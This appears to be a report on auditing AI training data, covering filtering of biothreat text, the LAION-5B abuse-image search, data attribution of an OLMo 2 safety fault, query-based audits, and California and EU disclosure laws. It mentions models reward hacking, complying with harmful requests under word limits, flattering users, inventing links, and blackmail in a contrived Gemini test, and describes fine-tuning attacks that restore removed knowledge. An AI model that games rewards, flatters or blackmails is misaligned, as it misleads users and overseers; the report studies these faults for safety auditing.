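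O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the unfiltered data, and the others on versions from which the team had removed text related to biological threats. A keyword list first flagged suspicious documents, and a small language model then classified them. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

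The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted substantially throughout. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had generally failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as those the team tested for comparison.

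300 million tokens equals 60,000 papers of 5,000 tokens each. An attacker skilled enough to assemble and use such a collection is presumably already dangerous. But the filtered models could use the missing information when it was included in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore retrieve what it wasn't trained on, so other safeguards are still needed.

The models were also small. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on about 80 times as many tokens, and a model on that scale might infer more of the filtered-out information from the remaining data. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether someone could carry out an attack. Biology is probably easier to filter than hacking, because dangerous biology is a small, fairly distinct part of the literature, while the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing it.

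Even so, the experiment makes the filter one of the most important things to know about an open-weight model. OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss establishes that a filter existed. If that filter worked as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the models' lack of biological knowledge should withstand a good deal of tampering. If it missed a large share of the material, the knowledge is still in the models, and only refusal training keeps users from getting it.

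An auditor can partly tell these cases apart by measuring how quickly dangerous knowledge returns under fine-tuning. If it returns within a few dozen steps, the model almost certainly already had it. Slow recovery suggests that the model lacked the knowledge, though the auditor may also have chosen poor training material. Figures for what the filter removed and missed would make the result much easier to interpret. The best time to ask for them is before release, because the developer can't recall the weights if the filter failed.

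### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

DeepSeek and Alibaba may be unusually secretive for open-weight developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford and other universities, allows a wider comparison. It has 100 indicators, each with an example and notes on what counts as adequate disclosure. The researchers gather information about each company's flagship model, partly from reports the companies submit, and score the company out of 100. Companies can respond before the scores are final.

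In the third edition, published in December 2025, 20 of the indicators cover training data. Twelve cover how a company acquired the data, including its five main sources of each type and the instructions it gave data workers. Three cover how it processed the data, and five cover properties such as size, languages and subjects.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The team replaced many indicators and made several others stricter. It also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Five of the 14 companies scored in 2024 had also dropped out.

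Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent.

The five open-weight developers scored higher than the eight closed ones in every broad area, including the resources that go into a model. Based on the published averages, the open group scored about 50 overall and the closed group about 35. IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for all of that lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed group.

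Selling mainly to businesses may explain how much a developer discloses better than releasing open weights does. On indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses, including IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged roughly five times as many points as the rest. A bank that buys a model probably asks where the data came from, but someone who downloads a model for free can't insist on an answer.

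Companies of both kinds tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their training data and what it contained. None of the 13, including IBM with its 95 points, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so the first audit question had no satisfactory public answer.

The Index measures disclosure, and a high score does not mean that a model is safe or that the disclosures would help an auditor. Disclosing what a company paid for licensed data counts as much as disclosing how it filtered the data. The scores also predate DeepSeek's 2026 reports, whose accounts of a length penalty and reward hacking would be useful in a safety audit, however they might score on an index that also serves many other purposes.

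### Closed and open-weight disclosure for each audit question

| Audit question | Closed developers | Open-weight developers | What the weights add | What still needs the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the developer train the model on the test? | Uneven: Anthropic describes its filters and their failures; OpenAI discloses an overlap for two GPT-5.4 tests | Little: DeepSeek describes steps against cheating during tests | Checks for memorised questions; repeat tests on a fixed version | Finding reworded copies and the share of the test that was in training |
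| 2. What dangerous knowledge went into the model? | Broad statements about filters, without amounts | OpenAI names the filter it reused for gpt-oss; DeepSeek's data sections mention none | Fine-tuning to remove refusals and measure how fast knowledge returns | What the filter removed and what it missed |
| 3. Which behaviour did training reward, and did anyone grade the reasoning? | Rewards for honesty and against sycophancy in GPT-5; several admissions of accidental grading | DeepSeek's length penalty and sources of tasks; OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss's reasoning | Tests of the resulting behaviour, including at different effort levels | Graders' instructions, practice tasks and scored rollouts, for teacher models too |
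| 4. What in training caused a misbehaviour? | Occasional investigations by the developer | DeepSeek's examples of reward hacking, without rates | Repeated attempts to reproduce it; comparison with the base model, where there is one | Finding the examples responsible and retraining without them |

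## What outsiders found when they could search the data

In a few cases, outsiders have been able to search a model's training data as well as test the model. The best-known search was of LAION-5B, a collection of about 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, published by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators.

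### The search of LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the collection for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not legally look for such images by eye. Checking every link automatically was also out of the question. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Thiel, gives the speed of the main checking service as five queries a second. At that rate, 5.8 billion links would take about 37 years. Thiel therefore narrowed the search in stages:

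1. LAION had stored an automatic estimate of how likely each picture was to be explicit. Thiel sent the links with the highest estimates to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection looked at the matches and weeded out mistakes.
3. Thiel used the confirmed images to find similar entries in the collection. This gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
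4. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian Centre checked the top results.
5. Thiel compared exact fingerprints in LAION's own records with a database held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Thiel's search of LAION's dataset found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About one link in 5.75 million was a confirmed instance, so a random sample of a million links would have had only a 16 percent chance of including any. Thiel succeeded because LAION had published its explicitness estimates and fingerprints along with the links, and because child protection groups already had databases to compare the fingerprints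 with.

The true total is disputed. About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were dead, so models had probably trained on images the search could no longer reach. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what the search found. LAION (2024) later compared its records with more than 16 million fingerprints and found 2,236 matches, which it calls an upper bound. But that figure covers only exact copies of material that child protection groups already knew about, so it doesn't rule out Thiel's guess.

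### What LAION and the model developers could repair

LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 and released a cleaned version eight months later. Anyone could compare the two versions to find the deleted links, so removing only the suspect ones would have created a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore deleted about 65 million entries, most of them harmless, to hide the suspect links among them. People who still had the old version could then safely delete everything missing from the new one.

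The models were much harder to repair. A developer can't delete an image from a model's weights the way it can delete a link from a list. It can train a new model on cleaner data, stop distributing the old one, or put filters around a version it hosts itself. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from a public repository in August 2024 and called this a planned retirement of unmaintained models. By then, people had probably built thousands of other models on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a case study published that November, Partnership on AI (2024) described such models as still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark web communities.

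A generator that has learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, even if it never trained on an abuse image. Thiel thought the abuse images in the training data probably had some influence on the models as well, but measuring it would have required training a model again without them.

### How OLMoTrace matches an answer to training text

Ai2's OLMoTrace lets anyone search a model's training data for the same words that appear in its answer. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3, so the search can cover alignment data as well as pretraining text.

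The tool depends on an index called a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. All the places where a phrase occurs are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. For 5.5 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings. The tool then works as follows:

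1. It splits the answer into tokens and, from each starting point, finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word somewhere in the training data.
2. It discards runs that start or stop in the middle of a word, cross the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer run.
3. It estimates how ordinary each remaining run is by multiplying together the overall frequencies of its tokens, and keeps those with the lowest product. These are mostly long runs or runs with rare words.
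4. It retrieves some of the training documents that contain each run and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.
5. It highlights the runs in the answer and shows the documents beside them.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, the tool may find thousands of documents with the same words, and removing any one of them would not change the answer. The model may also have learned something mainly from documents that worded it differently, which an exact search would miss. Some behaviour leaves no phrase to search for, because a model that has become too willing to help with harmful requests may comply in sentences that appear nowhere in its training data.

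A match may be all an auditor needs to establish contamination. If a search tool finds a benchmark question and its official solution in the training data, the model has trained on the test, whether or not this affected its score.

### Tracing a safety fault to preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, traced a fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by changing the data and retraining the model. Nobody had planted the fault. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused a request to write false information about a competitor. After preference training, it complied if the request also set a 50-word limit. Without the limit, both versions refused.

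The researchers used 150 requests of this kind to look for the preference pairs responsible. For each request, they recorded the model's average internal activity on the harmful answer and subtracted its activity on the refusal. The average of these differences is a vector b. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the preferred one, which gives a vector d. They then scored each pair by

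similarity = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

A high score means the pair pushes the model toward the fault. In the highest-scoring pairs, the request was typically for something crude or sexually explicit, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused.

The researchers then repeated the preference training with different changes to the data:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
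|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

This is causal evidence, which a text match can't provide. Removing the 30,000 pairs did not hurt scores in mathematics or instruction-following, though swapping the answers slightly lowered the mathematics score. Comparing checkpoints could have narrowed the fault down to preference training, but finding the pairs required the data.

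The largest improvement came from knowing which models had written the answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because four of the 20 models may have supplied many more than 30,000 pairs. Still, an auditor who knew the models' names could use them to decide which examples to ask for first.

Goodfire's researchers later studied Dolci, the alignment data released with Olmo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and use them to predict, before training, what a model will learn. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in what models learned.

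Outsiders found that training on about 260,000 Dolci pairs made models more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. The models also gave more web links on sensitive subjects, almost all of them made up. Average sycophancy hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed that the models began to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

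Goodfire sells the software it used. Its fixes only partly removed the false links and the flattery about physics. It is also unclear which models Goodfire tested. Ai2 describes the results as changes in Olmo, but Goodfire says it mostly trained other base models, from Llama-3.1-8B upwards, on Ai2's data. Either way, the faulty pairs are public, so anyone can check them.

### Querying a dataset without receiving it

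Most developers will not publish their data as Ai2 does. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested whether outsiders could search data that they were not allowed to see. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the procedure:

1. EleutherAI hosted the private dataset. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure but none of the real contents.
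2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI, playing the part of the developer, reviewed the code and could ask for changes.
4. Once EleutherAI had approved the code, it ran on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator.

The search tested whether the dataset contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous pathogens. The dataset had just over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Security Institute had supplied a set of documents with many references to the agents.

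The evaluator ranked documents with a standard formula that gives a high score to a document where a search term is frequent, especially if few other documents contain it:

score = frequency of the term in the document × log(N / n)

N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. The search flagged roughly 60 documents. The organisers knew which documents were relevant, so they could measure how well the search had worked.

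| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant (precision) | Relevant documents that the search found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

This was good enough to establish that the dataset contained the agents. To estimate how much relevant material there was, an auditor would need a correction:

relevant documents = flagged documents × precision / recall

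If the influenza search flagged 60 documents, for example, about 13 would be relevant, and the whole dataset would contain about 22 relevant documents. But in a real audit, nobody would know the search's precision or recall in advance. The auditor could ask the developer to add some marked documents to the dataset, then count how many the search found. OpenMined recommends that evaluators measure the performance of their search before running it on the hidden data.

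The demonstration also used a very small dataset. If the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 5.5 billion of them, more than 25,000 times as many as in the test. The influenza search flagged 0.03 percent of the test documents. At that rate, it would flag about 1.6 million documents in Olmo 3's data, far too many for a developer to inspect before releasing the results. The two organisations could have used a better search method, but say they chose a simple one because they were testing the procedure.

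A harder problem is that the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the code on the right data. EleutherAI had no reason to cheat, but a company with something to hide could load a cleaner dataset. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes secure chips that can prove what software they are running. These chips would stop a developer from altering the search program, but they would not prove that the model had trained on that dataset. To prove that, the developer would need to have recorded a fingerprint of the data at the time of training, in a form it could not change later.

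### The case for and against full release

Copyright is probably the hardest objection to answer, since a developer may be allowed to train on a book but not to republish it. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* describes two ways around this. LAION published links to images, and Google published code for rebuilding its C4 collection of web text. With either method, an auditor who rebuilds the collection later gets a different one, because web pages disappear. Storing fingerprints from the start helps a good deal. LAION had computed fingerprints of its images in early 2023 for another purpose, and these let it check for abuse images without opening the links.

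Releasing data can also expose private information. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links in LAION-5B to pictures that might reveal personal details about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed all that matched. An outsider could find the pictures because the dataset was public, but its release had also helped to circulate them. A developer can reduce this risk by giving access on request or by offering a search tool that blanks out sensitive details, as the ROOTS text collection's developers did. Neither measure would be enough to protect users' conversations with a chatbot.

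Hazardous content is a good reason to let auditors query the data instead of releasing it. Publishing the documents that a developer's biology filter removed would save an attacker much of the work of collecting them. An auditor who wants to know how well the filter worked needs only counts and a few examples to check under supervision.

The volume of data is a weaker objection, because auditors can search trillions of tokens without reading them all. Thiel did not look at a single image. A search needs a target, but methods like Goodfire's can reduce this problem by grouping the data and showing what each group would teach a model. One group in Dolci, which an auditor would probably not have thought to search for, consisted of requests for comic stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers contained the story, and the rejected ones were refusals.

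OpenMined argues that full release is out of the question for most commercial systems, and that even confidentiality agreements are almost impossible to enforce once someone has the data. It makes the query software, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. With query access, however, a developer can refuse a query. Thiel's investigation began after someone had noticed suspicious content in LAION-5B and failed to get anyone to act on it. If the collection had been private, the same people who had not acted would have decided whether an outsider could search it.

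Auditors can't retrain a model on data they don't have, unless the developer runs the training for them. Full release seems most worthwhile for alignment data that contains no user conversations, since outsiders can afford to retrain on it. For pretraining text, a well-designed search service would give auditors most of what they need with far less legal risk.

### Whether the findings apply to frontier models

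Olmo 3 is much smaller than the strongest closed models, and its developers had far less money for data, so a fault in Dolci is not evidence that OpenAI's or Anthropic's preference data has the same fault. Such faults may not disappear as models grow, since the problem with word limits was worse in the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. But both models are small by current standards, and frontier developers may rely much more on reinforcement learning, which Goodfire's experiments did not cover.

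The best comparison comes from two Google DeepMind researchers who could work with both Gemini and Olmo. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and other models did not: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait.

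For date confusion and blackmail, the main cause was the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. A likely explanation is that the remaining answers from the original teacher still carried the trait, while the new teacher's answers counteracted it. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the data are responsible.

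Goodfire's success in removing faulty pairs from OLMo 2 may therefore not carry over to a model like Gemini. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they looked at different stages of training. But an auditor should not accept a developer's statement that it filtered out the bad examples as proof that the behaviour is gone. Which model wrote the data mattered in both studies, so that finding does seem to carry over. Engels and Nanda could establish it for Gemini only because they worked at the company that trained it.

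## The training-data disclosure laws of California and the European Union

External auditors depend on what a company agrees to share or the law compels it to share. California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU also requires developers to prepare more detailed documents and give them to regulators on request. California, New York and Illinois have separate safety laws for the most advanced models, which might give auditors another way to get information.

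### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, and it covers releases from 2022 onward. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. A developer must post its documentation before each release and each substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning.

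The law, as set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve things:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points, or the types of label if the data has labels
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
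6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or processed them, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection
11. the dates of first use
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Five of the twelve need only a yes or no, and the question about cleaning needs little more.

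According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, California's law covers alignment data as well as pretraining data because its definition of training includes "testing, validating, or fine tuning". Preference pairs have labels, so a developer arguably has to state what kind of label it used, but it doesn't have to explain how the better answer was chosen. The developer's summary must also cover both test sets and training sets, but it doesn't have to state whether they overlap.

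Much depends on the phrase "high-level summary", which the law does not define. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset". According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators softened this partly because a developer's selection of datasets might be a trade secret. The firm argues that a single summary of all the datasets may still not comply, because readers couldn't tell who supplied each one. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* leaves open whether a line about a large corpus of internet text and images would be enough. The law sets no penalty of its own, but Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

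OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 250 words long and covers all of the company's systems together, so nobody could use it to compare two OpenAI models. It describes the data as "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content" and the processing as "a variety of techniques". OpenAI writes that it first used its datasets in 2021. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for further information.

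Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is better organised, with numbered headings that follow the law. Under sources, it lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" and includes "synthetic distilled data" among the proprietary ones. Distilled data is normally the output of another model, but the passage does not name the model.

On the checklist of data items, both statements get partial credit for sources (item 1). OpenAI's statement also gets a little credit for the makeup of its data (item 3) and for disclosing that it uses synthetic data (item 5). Inflection AI's does slightly better on item 5, because an auditor who finds odd behavior in its models would at least know to suspect that it came from a teacher model.

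Later statements may be no more detailed. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) said that many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic published, and would probably base their own statements on those two companies' disclosures.

### xAI's challenge to the law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, takes the company's trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth, and is too vague to follow.

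On 4 March 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win. A company must show that it is likely to win before a judge will block a law at this stage, so the ruling left open whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime.

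The appeal depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California's supporters want the more lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under that test, a state can make a business publish factual, uncontroversial information about its product if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to food ingredient labels.

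xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The statements so far favour California on this point, because no competitor could learn much from OpenAI's 250 words. But an auditor can't learn much from them either. If California defends the law by accepting summaries this general, it will be harder to argue later that the law requires more.

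Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also undermine the disclosure rules in the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A narrower ruling, for example that AB 2013 is too vague, would threaten those laws much less.

### The two layers of the EU rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. They must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

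The documentation is far closer to what an auditor needs. Annex XI of the Act requires it to cover where the data came from, how the provider selected and filtered it, what the model is designed to optimise for, and why the provider made the main design choices. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning in detail. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless their models pose systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

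These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

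Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. An evaluator working for the Office would therefore be in a much stronger position than one hired by a developer, because the Office could demand an explanation of the developer's graders and fine the company for withholding it. Other auditors have no right to see the documentation. Even those a developer engages under the EU's Code of Practice must rely on the Code's looser wording about "relevant training data".

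### How developers have complied in Europe

Before enforcement began, the largest developers mostly ignored the requirement to publish a public summary. In early 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries to grade for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). They reviewed five, mainly from open-source developers, and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four passed, including the summary for the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. This is a fair answer to complaints about the workload, but a weaker one to complaints that a summary would reveal secrets, since a developer that releases its data anyway reveals nothing new by summarising it.

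The prospect of fines seems to have improved compliance. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed on 30 July, more than seven months after OpenAI published that model's system card. OpenAI was on time for its next major model, as its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated one day before the model went on sale in the EU.

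The GPT-6 Astra summary is seven pages long. The table compares it with the checklist and shows what AB 2013 requires for each item and what OpenAI published in California.

| Data item | What AB 2013 requires | OpenAI's California statement | OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining sources and topics | Sources or owners | Broad kinds of source | Common Crawl by name; kinds of website, but no domain names |
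| 2. Dual-use data before and after filtering | Whether the developer processed the data, and why | "A variety of techniques" | "Safety filtering"; no topics or amounts |
| 3. Makeup of the data | Number and types of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | A size range for each medium; no shares by language or subject |
| 4. Keeping test questions out | Nothing | Nothing | No filters, but a latest collection date |
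| 5. Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Yes | Three OpenAI models by name; others unnamed; no instructions |
| 6. Fine-tuning examples | No separate entry | A mention of human trainers | Professionals' examples of office work; "safety" as one use of synthetic data |
| 7. Preference data | Types of label | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| 8–11. RL environments, rewards, scored rollouts, checkpoints | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

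Some of the EU form's questions are too coarse to help. For text, a provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Providers would tick the same box for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens as for one trained on 100 trillion. OpenAI also gave vague answers to more specific questions. In the space for the most relevant domain names it crawled, it entered categories such as "legal and government resources". On illegal content, it writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files, so a reader can't tell which it used.

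Two of the answers are useful to a safety evaluator. OpenAI states that it finished collecting the training data by 6 August 2026, so a test written after that date can't have been in the data. This doesn't show whether older tests were, but it lets an auditor compare them with tests that were not. OpenAI's California statement ("we continue to collect data today") doesn't allow that comparison.

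OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Teacher models can pass on unwanted traits, as one did to Gemini, so an auditor of GPT-6 Astra should check whether it shares these three models' faults. A grader accidentally saw some of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning, so the auditor should also ask whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on that model's reasoning. If it was, any reluctance GPT-5.4 Thinking had to mention certain things could have passed to GPT-6 Astra without another grading error.

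OpenAI adds that it used specialised internal models and other companies' models for purposes that include safety and evaluation, but it doesn't name them. These are probably the models an auditor would most want to know about.

### What the summaries can do for safety

The people who designed these summaries mostly had readers other than auditors in mind. Four of the twelve items in AB 2013 concern intellectual property, purchases, personal information and consumer information. The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology defends the law chiefly as consumer protection, and then as a help to public health, child safety and privacy. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. Much of the EU form therefore covers licences, web crawlers, users' data and whether the provider respects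 requests not to use a website for training.

Some supporters nevertheless claim safety benefits that the law can't deliver. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and a group of AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can hide problems, such as benchmark contamination, that "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right about contamination, as Anthropic's correction of its ARC-AGI-1 claim showed, but a developer could comply fully with AB 2013 without mentioning contamination.

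CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* makes a similar argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against such misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* support the claim about removing data, at least for biology. But AB 2013 only requires developers to state whether they processed the data and why, so a developer whose filter missed half of the dangerous material could make the same statement as one whose filter missed almost none.

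The case for the summaries as a first step is stronger. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who both work for the group that filed the brief about ingredient labels, compare them to early rules on food, medicines and cars, which made products safer despite industry opposition. They also cite the child abuse images in LAION-5B, which the public learned about only because outsiders could examine the dataset. That example supports opening datasets more than publishing summaries, because a summary of LAION-5B would have described billions of captioned pictures from the public web, and nobody could have found the abuse images from that description.

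Comparing OpenAI's two documents gives better evidence. The California law requires a developer to state whether it used synthetic data, and OpenAI answered in one sentence. The EU form has a box for the names of the models that generated the synthetic data, and OpenAI named three. The EU's fines may also have encouraged a fuller answer, but OpenAI evidently could disclose the names without serious harm, and did so when a form required it. The Commission could add boxes for how much dual-use data the filters removed and whether any grader saw the chain of thought, each of which would take a line or two to answer.

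### Orr's objection to disclosing contents without reasons

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, an essay Will Orr published in October 2026, argues that knowing what is in a dataset, even in detail, reveals little about why the developer put it there or how anyone could contest the decision. Developers build datasets through a series of improvised choices. When they document the work later, they tend to present it as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides the points where they could have decided differently.

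Web crawlers are one of Orr's examples. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages from English-language institutions. OpenAI's EU summary names the company's crawler and explains which website instructions the crawler obeys, but doesn't explain how the crawler chooses among the pages it is allowed to collect.

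Orr is mainly concerned with bias and people's rights, but a developer's reasons for its data decisions can matter for safety too. Suppose a developer loosened its biology filter because the stricter version made the model worse at answering medical questions. An auditor who knew this, and not just the removal rate, would know to test dangerous questions that resemble medical ones.

For safety, though, Orr probably puts too little weight on the data's contents. Goodfire traced OLMo 2's fault with word limits to particular preference pairs without needing to know why Ai2 had included them. An auditor who finds a test question in the training data doesn't need to know how it got there to distrust the score. Contents are also easier to check than reasons. If developers write tidy accounts of their methods after the fact, as Orr believes, a law that required them to give reasons might produce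 more such accounts. Records from the time of the decision, such as the results that led a team to loosen a filter, would be much better evidence. The EU's technical documentation must include the rationale for design choices, but the public doesn't see it.

### Whether frontier safety laws give auditors access to data

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to the developers of the most advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, after which government bodies verify the companies' claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report to what extent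 outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 does not require developers to hire evaluators or to give them access to training or alignment data. A company could comply by reporting that an outside group had queried the model for a week. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition gives an auditor some reason to trust a published claim about, say, a biology filter, but no way to check it.

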